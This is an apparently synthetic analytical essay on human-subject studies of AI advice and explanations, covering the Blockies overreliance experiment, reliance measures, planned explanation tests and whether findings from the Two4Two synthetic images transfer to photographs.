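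Participants see pictures presented as X-rays of imaginary creatures, also called Blockies, and decide whether each creature has an invented bone disease. There are four symptoms:

- a strongly bent spine
- main bones with an unusual, pointed shape
- a large difference in shape between the main and the secondary bones
- legs that are stretched out.

A creature is ill if it has at least two of the four symptoms, so a healthy creature may have one. The legs' position, which defined the classes in Two4Two, is now only one of these symptoms. The rule is quick to learn, but it is hard to apply because healthy spines also bend a little and healthy bones vary in shape, so participants have to judge how strong each symptom is.

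This rule makes it harder to measure which symptoms the model uses, because one symptom can substitute for another, as the beak and tail can in FunnyBirds. A creature with three symptoms is still ill after the researcher removes any one of them. Testing each symptom on creatures that have exactly one of the other three is better, because its presence then determines the diagnosis. Johnson's first version reports the network's accuracy but not which symptoms the network relies on.

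The advice comes from MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network that Johnson trained on 40,000 Blockies. For the main task, he chose 40 images with the kind of unusual positions that cut the network's accuracy from 90% to 69%. The network diagnosed 28 of the 40 correctly.

These are genuine errors, whereas a researcher who scripts a classifier has to decide which images it gets wrong and could easily choose ones that people find obvious. But a position that confuses the network may also hide a symptom from the participants, so they may be least able to check the advice when it is wrong. This probably happens with real medical images too, but it means that the amount of overreliance depends partly on which images the researcher selects.

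### Low and raised stakes

Johnson recruited 60 people through Prolific. He expected the study to take about 45 minutes and excluded seven people who finished in under 20, as well as one whose data file was damaged. That left 24 people in the low-stakes group and 28 in the raised-stakes group.

Everyone read a tutorial, which they could keep for reference, and practised on X-rays shown with the AI's advice and the true diagnosis. The AI was right about 14 of the 20 tutorial images, so participants could learn that it made mistakes. They diagnosed the 40 main images without the AI, then diagnosed the same 40 again, in a different order, with its advice.

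The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening, that treatment was invasive and costly, and that a wrong diagnosis caused severe distress. They could earn part of a £4.50 bonus from 75% accuracy and all of it above 90%. They saw on-screen reminders of the stakes and the bonus during the task. The low-stakes group read about a mild disease with a simple treatment, and could earn part of a £1.50 bonus above 60% accuracy and all of it from 75%. At the end, Johnson explained the deception and offered everyone £4.50.

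The bonus rules differ in both the amount and the accuracy required. A participant who always followed the AI would be right 70% of the time, earning part of the bonus in the low-stakes group but nothing in the raised-stakes group. The raised-stakes group therefore had a stronger financial reason to question the advice.

### Four measures of reliance

Overreliance and underreliance compare the final answer with the advice:

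overreliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

underreliance = correct advice rejected / all correct advice

Johnson's first version uses the terms "healthy distrust" for one minus overreliance and "healthy trust" for one minus underreliance.

These measures ignore what the person thought before seeing the advice. Two others count only the images on which the person's first answer and the AI's disagreed, and on which one of them was therefore right:

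relative AI reliance = switched to the AI's correct answer / first wrong while the AI was right

relative self-reliance = kept the correct answer / first right while the AI was wrong

Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Researchers judged only the final answers in ten of them and used the relative measures, introduced in 2023, in another ten. In the other two, they assessed whether the AI's influence on the person was helpful or harmful.

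The following table shows the answers of an invented participant in the Blockies study.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 17 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

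Her accuracy rises from 25 of 40 (62.5%) to 28 of 40 (70%). The four measures are

overreliance = (4 + 4) / 12 ≈ 67%

underreliance = (1 + 3) / 28 ≈ 14%

relative AI reliance = 7 / (7 + 3) = 70%

relative self-reliance = 3 / (3 + 4) ≈ 43%

Four of the eight cases of overreliance are images she had already got wrong on her own, so the advice may not have caused these errors. Raees and Papangelis report the criticism that plain overreliance does not distinguish people who gave in to the AI from people who happened to agree with it. Relative self-reliance avoids this problem, but here it is based on only seven images.

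Her accuracy also improves without her getting any better at telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice. Before seeing any advice, she gave the same answer as the AI on 64% of the images it got right and 42% of those it got wrong, a gap of 23 percentage points. With the advice, she agrees with it on 86% and 67%, a gap of 19 points. She gains accuracy because she agrees with the AI more often and it is usually right. She ends up exactly as accurate as the AI alone, although at least one of them was initially right about 35 of the 40 images.

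### What the stakes changed

Both groups diagnosed more accurately with the AI than without it, but both made more errors on the images the AI got wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and overreliance was higher with raised stakes (r = 0.27). Johnson had predicted that raised stakes would improve accuracy and reduce overreliance.

Without the AI, the two groups spent about the same time on their diagnoses. With its advice, both became faster, but the raised-stakes group took longer than the low-stakes group. Johnson interprets the extra time as extra effort, but it evidently did not help people reject wrong advice.

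In the 2026 version, relative self-reliance was 0.42 with low stakes and 0.33 with raised stakes (p = 0.054). This difference is in the same direction as the result for overreliance but does not independently support it, because both measures use the participants' answers to the same 12 images. For someone who first got seven of these right, a difference of 0.09 amounts to less than one image.

The evidence for higher overreliance is also weaker than the word "significant" suggests. For the test Johnson used, r is normally the test statistic z divided by the square root of the number of participants. That gives z = 0.27 × √52 ≈ 1.95 and a p-value of about 0.05, almost the same as for self-reliance. The figures for decision time also seem inconsistent. The first version reports an effect size of d = 0.44 and a p-value of at most 0.05, but with one average time per person, an effect of that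 size in groups of 24 and 28 would give a p-value of about 0.12.

A larger experiment supports the Blockies study's finding that people take more time when they have more to lose but do not use advice better. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people alone do little better than chance. Each correct answer earned $0.50, and in one condition each wrong answer cost $0.80. The penalty made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Among those who received advice without an explanation, relative self-reliance fell by about 6%.

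This makes it unsafe to assume that participants in a low-stakes online study would be more critical if the decision mattered more, but it does not establish that raising the stakes causes overreliance.

### Practice, sample size and other limits

Every participant saw the images first without the AI and then with it. By the second round they had diagnosed 40 more creatures, so some of the gain in accuracy and speed may be due to practice. Johnson varied the order of the images, and people in pilot studies did not notice that they were seeing them again. This makes it less likely that participants remembered individual answers, but they could still have improved at the task. A third group that diagnosed the images twice without the AI would show how much practice alone helps.

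Practice is less of a problem for the comparison between low and raised stakes, because both groups went through the same two rounds. But the relative measures count every answer changed between rounds as a response to the advice, although people also change their minds for no particular reason. A participant who guessed in both rounds and ignored the AI would on average score 0.5 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The reported averages of 0.42 and 0.33 are lower, which suggests that the advice drew people away from correct answers.

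Haduong and Smith avoided the gap by asking for a first answer to each review immediately before showing the advice. Most researchers ask for a first answer either at this point or in an earlier step, as in 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis. However, people who have just committed to an answer may examine the advice more critically than they would in ordinary use. The Blockies design keeps the second round closer to ordinary use but makes it harder to tell why an answer changed.

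Johnson's study also had 52 participants, far fewer than the average of about 309 in the review. With groups of 24 and 28, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. Johnson acknowledges the small sample and describes the study mainly as a test of the framework.

The raised-stakes condition changed the story, the size of the bonus, the accuracy needed to earn it and the reminders all at once, so even a larger sample would not show which of these mattered. The two groups did not differ in how important they said a correct diagnosis was. The story could also have changed which mistake people feared. Someone who thinks the disease is fatal may prefer to call a creature ill when unsure, and will then follow wrong advice more often when the AI says "ill" and less often when it says "healthy". Reporting overreliance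 separately for the two kinds of wrong advice would show whether this happened.

The framework is closer to a human-grounded evaluation by Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, because lay people do a simplified version of a doctor's task. Johnson, however, calls it application-grounded.

### Adding an explanation

The AI in Johnson's study gave diagnoses without explaining them. He planned to test several types of explanation with Blockies next, but no such study seems to have appeared yet. His group's publication list at Paderborn University's *TRR 318*, a research centre on explainability, contains only the 2025 paper on Blockies and an earlier review. According to TRR 318's *Independent research group* page, the group aims to find which explanations and interactions best prevent people from trusting unreliable advice too much.

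The simplest way to add an explanation would be to keep the stakes the same for everyone and randomly assign people to advice alone or advice with an explanation. Both groups would answer each image once before seeing the advice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends a pilot without explanations to find out what people can already do and what information they lack. If participants in the pilot reliably notice stretched legs but overlook pointed bones, an explanation that points out the legs adds little.

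One format is a list of the symptoms the AI has detected. To make sure the list determines the diagnosis, the researcher could use a concept bottleneck model, which first detects named features and then bases its answer only on them. The generator's saved values provide the labels to train it. If the list includes stretched legs, participants can check whether the legs in the image are stretched.

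Some participants will not check the model's list of detected features. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) asked people to distinguish two species of sparrow with the help of such a list. In one condition, they could interact with the detected features. They interacted with 33% of the features that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right, so they noticed some of the errors. But 30 of the 86 people in this condition never interacted with a feature. In Blockies, a symptom that the model has missed may be harder to catch than one it has wrongly reported, because the missed symptom is not on the list, so researchers should analyse the two kinds of error separately.

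A saliency map would be less informative because two of the four symptoms concern the shape of the same bones. Counterfactuals could show the shape, but they would have to remove two symptoms from an ill creature with three to change its diagnosis.

### What would count as a benefit

*Explanations are a Means to an End* defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in accuracy between people with and without it. For reliance on advice, this is not enough. With 28 correct and 12 wrong pieces of advice,

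accuracy = 100% − 0.7 × underreliance − 0.3 × overreliance

Suppose an explanation merely makes the AI more persuasive, so that people follow both correct and wrong advice five percentage points more often. Underreliance falls by five points and overreliance rises by five. If 70% of the advice is correct, accuracy rises by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points. The explanation appears to help, although people are no better at recognising wrong advice.

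In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not correct the AI's errors more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not depend significantly on whether the advice was right. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

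Explanations can also improve one kind of reliance while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than those who received no explanation. The same explanation could look useful with one selection of images and harmful with another, because its effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

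A reasonable criterion for Blockies would be that overreliance is lower than with advice alone and underreliance rises by no more than a margin set in advance. A ten-point fall in overreliance adds three points of accuracy, which a 4.3-point rise in underreliance would cancel out, so the margin should be clearly below four points.

Twelve wrong AI answers per person give only a rough estimate of overreliance. If someone's true rate is 67%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 14 points in the measured rate. If true rates also differ between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, the total standard deviation is about 24 points. Detecting a ten-point difference would then take about 92 people per group, by the formula used earlier. Doubling the number of wrong answers would reduce this to about 78, but it would also lengthen the session or make the AI less accurate. Showing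 that underreliance stays within a narrow margin could require even more people.

The result may also depend on how hard the images are. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. A researcher could test this with Blockies by rendering each creature in both an ordinary position and a twisted one that makes its symptoms harder to see. She would have to select pairs for which the network gives the same wrong diagnosis both times. If the explanation reduced overreliance only for the ordinary positions, it would be helping people where they could most easily have found the error themselves.

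## Judging whether the results carry over to photographs

Nobody outside a study needs to tell Peekies from Stretchies, so the Two4Two results are useful only if they help predict what would happen with photographs. Sixt and colleagues believe that they do, in one direction. They designed the dataset to reproduce difficulties of real images in an abstract form, and they conclude that a method that performs poorly on Two4Two would probably also perform poorly on photographs with overlapping features. This conclusion needs three premises, although they spell out only the first:

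- Two4Two shares certain difficulties with photographs, such as features that occupy the same pixels.
- A method that fails on Two4Two fails because of these difficulties.
- Photographs offer nothing that would help people overcome them.

Even if all three premises are true, a method that succeeds on Two4Two may still fail on photographs. A Two4Two image has ten attributes, while a photograph may contain dozens of objects, a cluttered background and features nobody has thought of. Good results on Two4Two are therefore only a reason to test the method on photographs.

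Failure on synthetic images is more informative than success, but only if its cause also exists in photographs. In a comparison by Bender and colleagues, three counterfactual methods that worked on photographs of faces mostly failed on much simpler synthetic squares. A researcher who had tried the squares first might have discarded all three. The comparison involved no participants, but a study with people could go wrong in the same way.

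The failure of the concept-based explanations on Two4Two may not carry over to photographs. The concepts correlated only weakly with the logit, and the display left out the model's scores. If these were the main causes of the failure, a better version of the method might succeed on photographs, and even on Two4Two.

### Differences that could change the outcome

Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that other biases might be easier or harder to see. They chose a colour bias that about half of the participants in their preliminary study found with the baseline grid. Nearly everyone may find an obvious watermark in a photograph without an explanation, while people may overlook a slight blur in the background even when a saliency map highlights the right area. The Two4Two results apply most directly to biases between these extremes.

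The unfamiliar animals may put concept-based explanations at a disadvantage. People can name a highlighted wheel or striped coat, but a highlighted group of blocks could stand for colour, shape or posture. Familiar objects also make it easier to guess what the model uses, which would raise scores in the comparison group too. The animals are therefore a disadvantage only if an explanation adds more to people's scores with photographs than with Two4Two.

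The baseline grid is unusually clear for Two4Two because the dataset has only two classes, so one score covers the whole range from Peeky to Stretchy. A classifier for 200 bird species has 200 scores. Sixt and colleagues suggest comparing one class with another, while Colin and colleagues point out that any problem with many classes can be turned into a choice between one class and all the rest. But images of the 199 other species have little in common, so participants would find it harder to spot a pattern in the half of the grid that shows them. Counterfactuals might then have a larger advantage than they had on Two4Two.

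Another difference is that the network learned only from Two4Two images, whereas developers of photograph classifiers often take a network already trained on a large general image collection and train it further. Such a network may have learned patterns that people recognise more easily, which would help concept-based explanations. It may also have biases from its earlier training that the researcher did not plant and does not know about.

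### The case for photographs and real tasks

These differences are a good reason to test explanations on the images people will use. A similar argument applies to tasks. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that results on proxy tasks, such as predicting an AI's answer, did not predict how well people made decisions with the AI's help. Bias discovery is also a proxy task, because participants make no decisions with the AI's help.

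Using photographs does not solve this problem, because most studies with photographs also use proxy tasks. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with bird photographs and ImageNet, a large public set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They acknowledge that their set-up is far from real use, and that ideally bird experts would choose between explanation methods for a system they work with.

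Uncontrolled photographs also make failures hard to diagnose. If radiologists gain nothing from an explanation, the method may have misrepresented the model, the display may have been confusing, or the radiologists may already have known what the explanation showed. The researcher cannot tell which of these happened without knowing what the model actually relied on. Controlled images are therefore best for finding out why an explanation fails, although real tasks are best for deciding whether to use a system.

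### When saliency maps help with photographs

Colin and colleagues compared six kinds of saliency map on three sets of photographs. Participants studied five images with saliency maps and the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They repeated this twice with new examples. The table shows their accuracy relative to that of people who studied the images without maps, so 1.00 means the maps gave no benefit.

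| Saliency method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The maps helped most with huskies and wolves, where the model relied on the background. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the model's answers correctly, compared with 62.9% without maps. No method helped with the foxes.

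Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps show people where to look but not what to look for. This matters little when the classifier relies on snow, which lies outside the animal, but more when it relies on a fox's ears. In support, they found that the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

This agrees with Sixt and colleagues' premise that overlapping features also cause difficulties in real photographs. But the evidence is a correlation across six methods and only three sets of images, which also differed in subject and in how hard they were for participants. With a rendered dataset, a researcher could change how similar the classes look while keeping everything else the same.

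The results for huskies and wolves also show the limits of the Two4Two study. The biased attributes in Two4Two belong to the animal itself, so the study cannot measure how much explanations help with a bias in a separate part of the picture, such as the background. A disappointing result on Two4Two is therefore not a reason to stop using saliency maps to find background biases.

### Noticing a bias and rejecting the model

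In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With two of the three kinds of map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With the third kind, the median was 3 for both models.

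Most people who judged the biased model said the maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended it. This agrees with the pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, in which people approved models they knew were biased. Testers were harsher on a model trained with wrong labels (medians of 1, 2 and 1), mainly because they could see its mistaken predictions. Since all the testers saw maps, the study cannot show how much the maps contributed.

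The later study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a group without explanations. To test whether people need to know what they are looking for, the researchers told only some of the 200 participants about possible misleading cues in the photographs. They tested SmoothGrad, which is a saliency method; TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to predefined concepts; and a method that shows the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median recommendations.

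| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Biased model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Biased model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the cue and saw TCAV explanations tended to reject the biased model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when people don't know about the cue. The median ratings are slightly more encouraging, since uninformed participants rated the biased model 3 with an explanation and 4 without one. But a rating of 3 means doubt, and people who saw influential training images were just as doubtful about the sound model.

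The Two4Two questionnaire names every attribute, so its participants were more like the informed group than the uninformed one. TCAV's success is compatible with the poor results for concepts on Two4Two, because Sixt and colleagues let an algorithm choose the concepts, whereas TCAV can directly test a suspicion that somebody already has.

The explanations in both studies also raised false alarms. In computed tests, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps often highlighted a text tag even when the model ignored it, much as the Two4Two counterfactuals changed the background.

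### Example images can inform or mislead

The baseline grid's good results have a parallel in work with photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two photographs would strongly activate a particular part of a network. Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs that activated that part, and 82% after seeing artificial images computed to activate it as strongly as possible, compared with 50% for guessing. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed that photographs helped more.

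Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by choosing photographs with very high or very low activations. Their participants also judged one part of a network, not the features behind its final answer. The results support the view that new methods should be compared with ordinary examples, but they do not show that examples reveal biases.

Examples can do harm when people use them to judge a single answer. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 people to identify three similar species of wild bee. Each person labelled ten photographs alone, ten with an AI's help and ten more alone. The AI's help improved accuracy, but adding an explanation did not improve it significantly further. People did no better on the last ten photographs than on the first ten.

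When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its prediction agreed with it 47% of the time. This rose to 63% and 69% with two methods that showed similar training images, but stayed at 45% and 48% with two concept-based methods. These figures are based on few AI errors, because the photographs came from a pool of only 45. Still, they are a reason not to conclude from Two4Two that examples are always the safest choice. The baseline grid shows images from both classes across the whole range of scores, whereas three images chosen for their similarity mainly make the AI's answer look plausible.

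Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, got better results with another kind of example. Their classifiers compare patches of a new photograph with patches of training images, and the explanation shows the five best-matching pairs for each of up to five training images. For each of six displays, about 60 people judged whether the AI's labels for ImageNet photographs were right, and about as many judged its labels for bird photographs. People rejected wrong labels more accurately with the matched patches than with the other displays.

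One possible reason is that these classifiers' answers actually depend on the patches shown, so a poor match means the answer has a poor basis. Nguyen and colleagues also admitted only people who got every question in a practice test right. A direct comparison would be needed to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of selecting participants.

### Results also vary between sets of photographs

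In *HIVE*, 950 people took part in 19 small studies of four explanation methods. Some saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. For bird photographs with Grad-CAM maps, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. Others saw explanations for four unnamed classes and had to pick the correct class. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, which is about the same as guessing.

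Kim and colleagues also tested models that compare parts of a bird with stored patches, called prototypes. For one of these models, people's ratings of how similar the patches looked barely correlated with the model's scores (0.06). The concepts on Two4Two may have caused a similar mismatch between people and the network.

*HIVE* had no comparison group without explanations, because such a group would have had nothing to judge once the class names were removed. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE's displays hid the strength of each match and grouped the prototypes by class, unlike the models. HIVE's results may therefore partly reflect how the explanations were displayed, as may the results for concepts on Two4Two.

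A method's success also depends on what the photographs show. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed people only 5% of each photograph and asked whether it matched a label. Two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, selected some of the visible parts, and other people selected the rest. In the first experiment, 24 participants took about 0.94 seconds to answer for indoor scenes with Grad-CAM and 1.21 seconds with XRAI. For photographs of single objects, the times were almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.96 seconds.

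Across three experiments, Grad-CAM worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but poorly for objects, while XRAI showed the opposite pattern. A study that used only landscapes would have predicted the results for lighthouses poorly. Studies that use only photographs therefore also face the problem of whether their results carry over to other kinds of images.

Recent work has not settled whether the results carry over to photographs. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked concepts they considered misleading in models trained on two photographic datasets. The study had only six sessions, too few to estimate how often people miss a bias. In Müller and Klausing's 2026 railway experiment, people were indifferent to a repeated background. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people rarely reject a model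 because of a cue nobody has mentioned to them.

### Images between abstract animals and photographs

A researcher can make controlled images more realistic, but each way of doing so gives up some control.

| Images | What she can still control | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with an added cue | Where the cue appears and how often | Knowledge of what else the model uses |
| Rendered objects in real photographs | The object's shape, colour and position | Control over the background's contents |
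| Photorealistic rendered scenes | Every setting of the scene | Participants' lack of prior knowledge, if the objects are familiar |
| Photographs edited by a generative model | Which change she asks for | Certainty that nothing else has changed |

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) added a cue, either a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to photographs and X-rays. To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many the model then assigned to the class linked with the cue. They called a model biased if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

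Sixt and colleagues suggest using augmented reality to render objects into photographs of real scenes. A researcher could add a rendered car to a photograph of a street and change only the car's colour. The car must match the lighting of the street, or participants will take the visible edge around it as a sign that the car matters. Rendering the whole scene avoids this mismatch but takes more work, and changing the car's colour will also change its reflections on nearby surfaces.

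Generative models can edit a photograph, but they may change the background while recolouring a car. Having people inspect samples, as was done for the SUB benchmark, reduces this risk. The classifier may also react to traces of the editing process. To measure this, the researcher can have the generative model reproduce the photograph without an intended change and see how much the logit changes. She should then compare the edited picture with this copy instead of the original.

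### Measuring transfer directly

None of the studies above tested the same explanation method with the same task on both abstract and realistic images. A researcher could do this with Two4Two and a set of photorealistic images of beetles from two invented species. The position of one pair of legs would define the species, and the beetle's colour would have the same predictive bias as in Two4Two.

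She would train the same type of network on each set and adjust the biases until colour had about the same effect on both networks. She would also run pilots to check that about the same number of people find the colour bias with the baseline grid in both sets, so that explanations have equal room to improve on the baseline.

Participants would then see one set of images with either the baseline grid or counterfactuals. Different people should see each set, because someone who has found the colour bias in one will look for it in the other. The tutorials, questions, number of images and exclusion rules should be as similar as possible. The difference in transfer is

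D = (counterfactuals − grid, beetles) − (counterfactuals − grid, Two4Two)

If D is close to zero, counterfactuals help about equally with both sets. Comparing the gains is better than comparing raw scores, because one set may be easier than the other.

Such a comparison needs many participants. For one yes-or-no question, the earlier formula for sample size becomes

n per group = 7.84 × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups] / D²

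Suppose counterfactuals again raise correct answers about colour from 59% to 82% on Two4Two. The table shows how many people the researcher would need if the gain disappeared or halved with the beetles, under the same assumptions about exclusions and costs as before.

| Correct answers with beetles, grid and counterfactuals | D | Needed per group | To recruit in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
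| 59% and 59% | −23 points | 130 | 650 | about £5,700 |
| 59% and 70.5% | −11.5 points | 498 | 2,490 | about £21,800 |

With 130 people per group, the researcher would probably notice if the gain disappeared but could easily miss a gain that had halved, so she should report the interval of plausible values for D.

To test Sixt and colleagues' argument itself, she would have to include methods that fail on Two4Two, such as their concept-based explanations. A method that did worse than the grid on Two4Two but better on the beetles would be a counterexample. The argument is about what is likely, so one counterexample would not refute it, and she would need several methods to estimate how often failure on Two4Two carries over to photographs.

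If the results differed, further image sets could help explain why. Placing the abstract animals on photographic backgrounds would test the effect of clutter, and replacing the invented beetles with familiar animals would test the effect of prior knowledge. A researcher could also repeat the beetle study with a network first trained on ordinary photographs. Asking participants to classify difficult beetles with the model's advice would show whether those who discover its biases also make better decisions.
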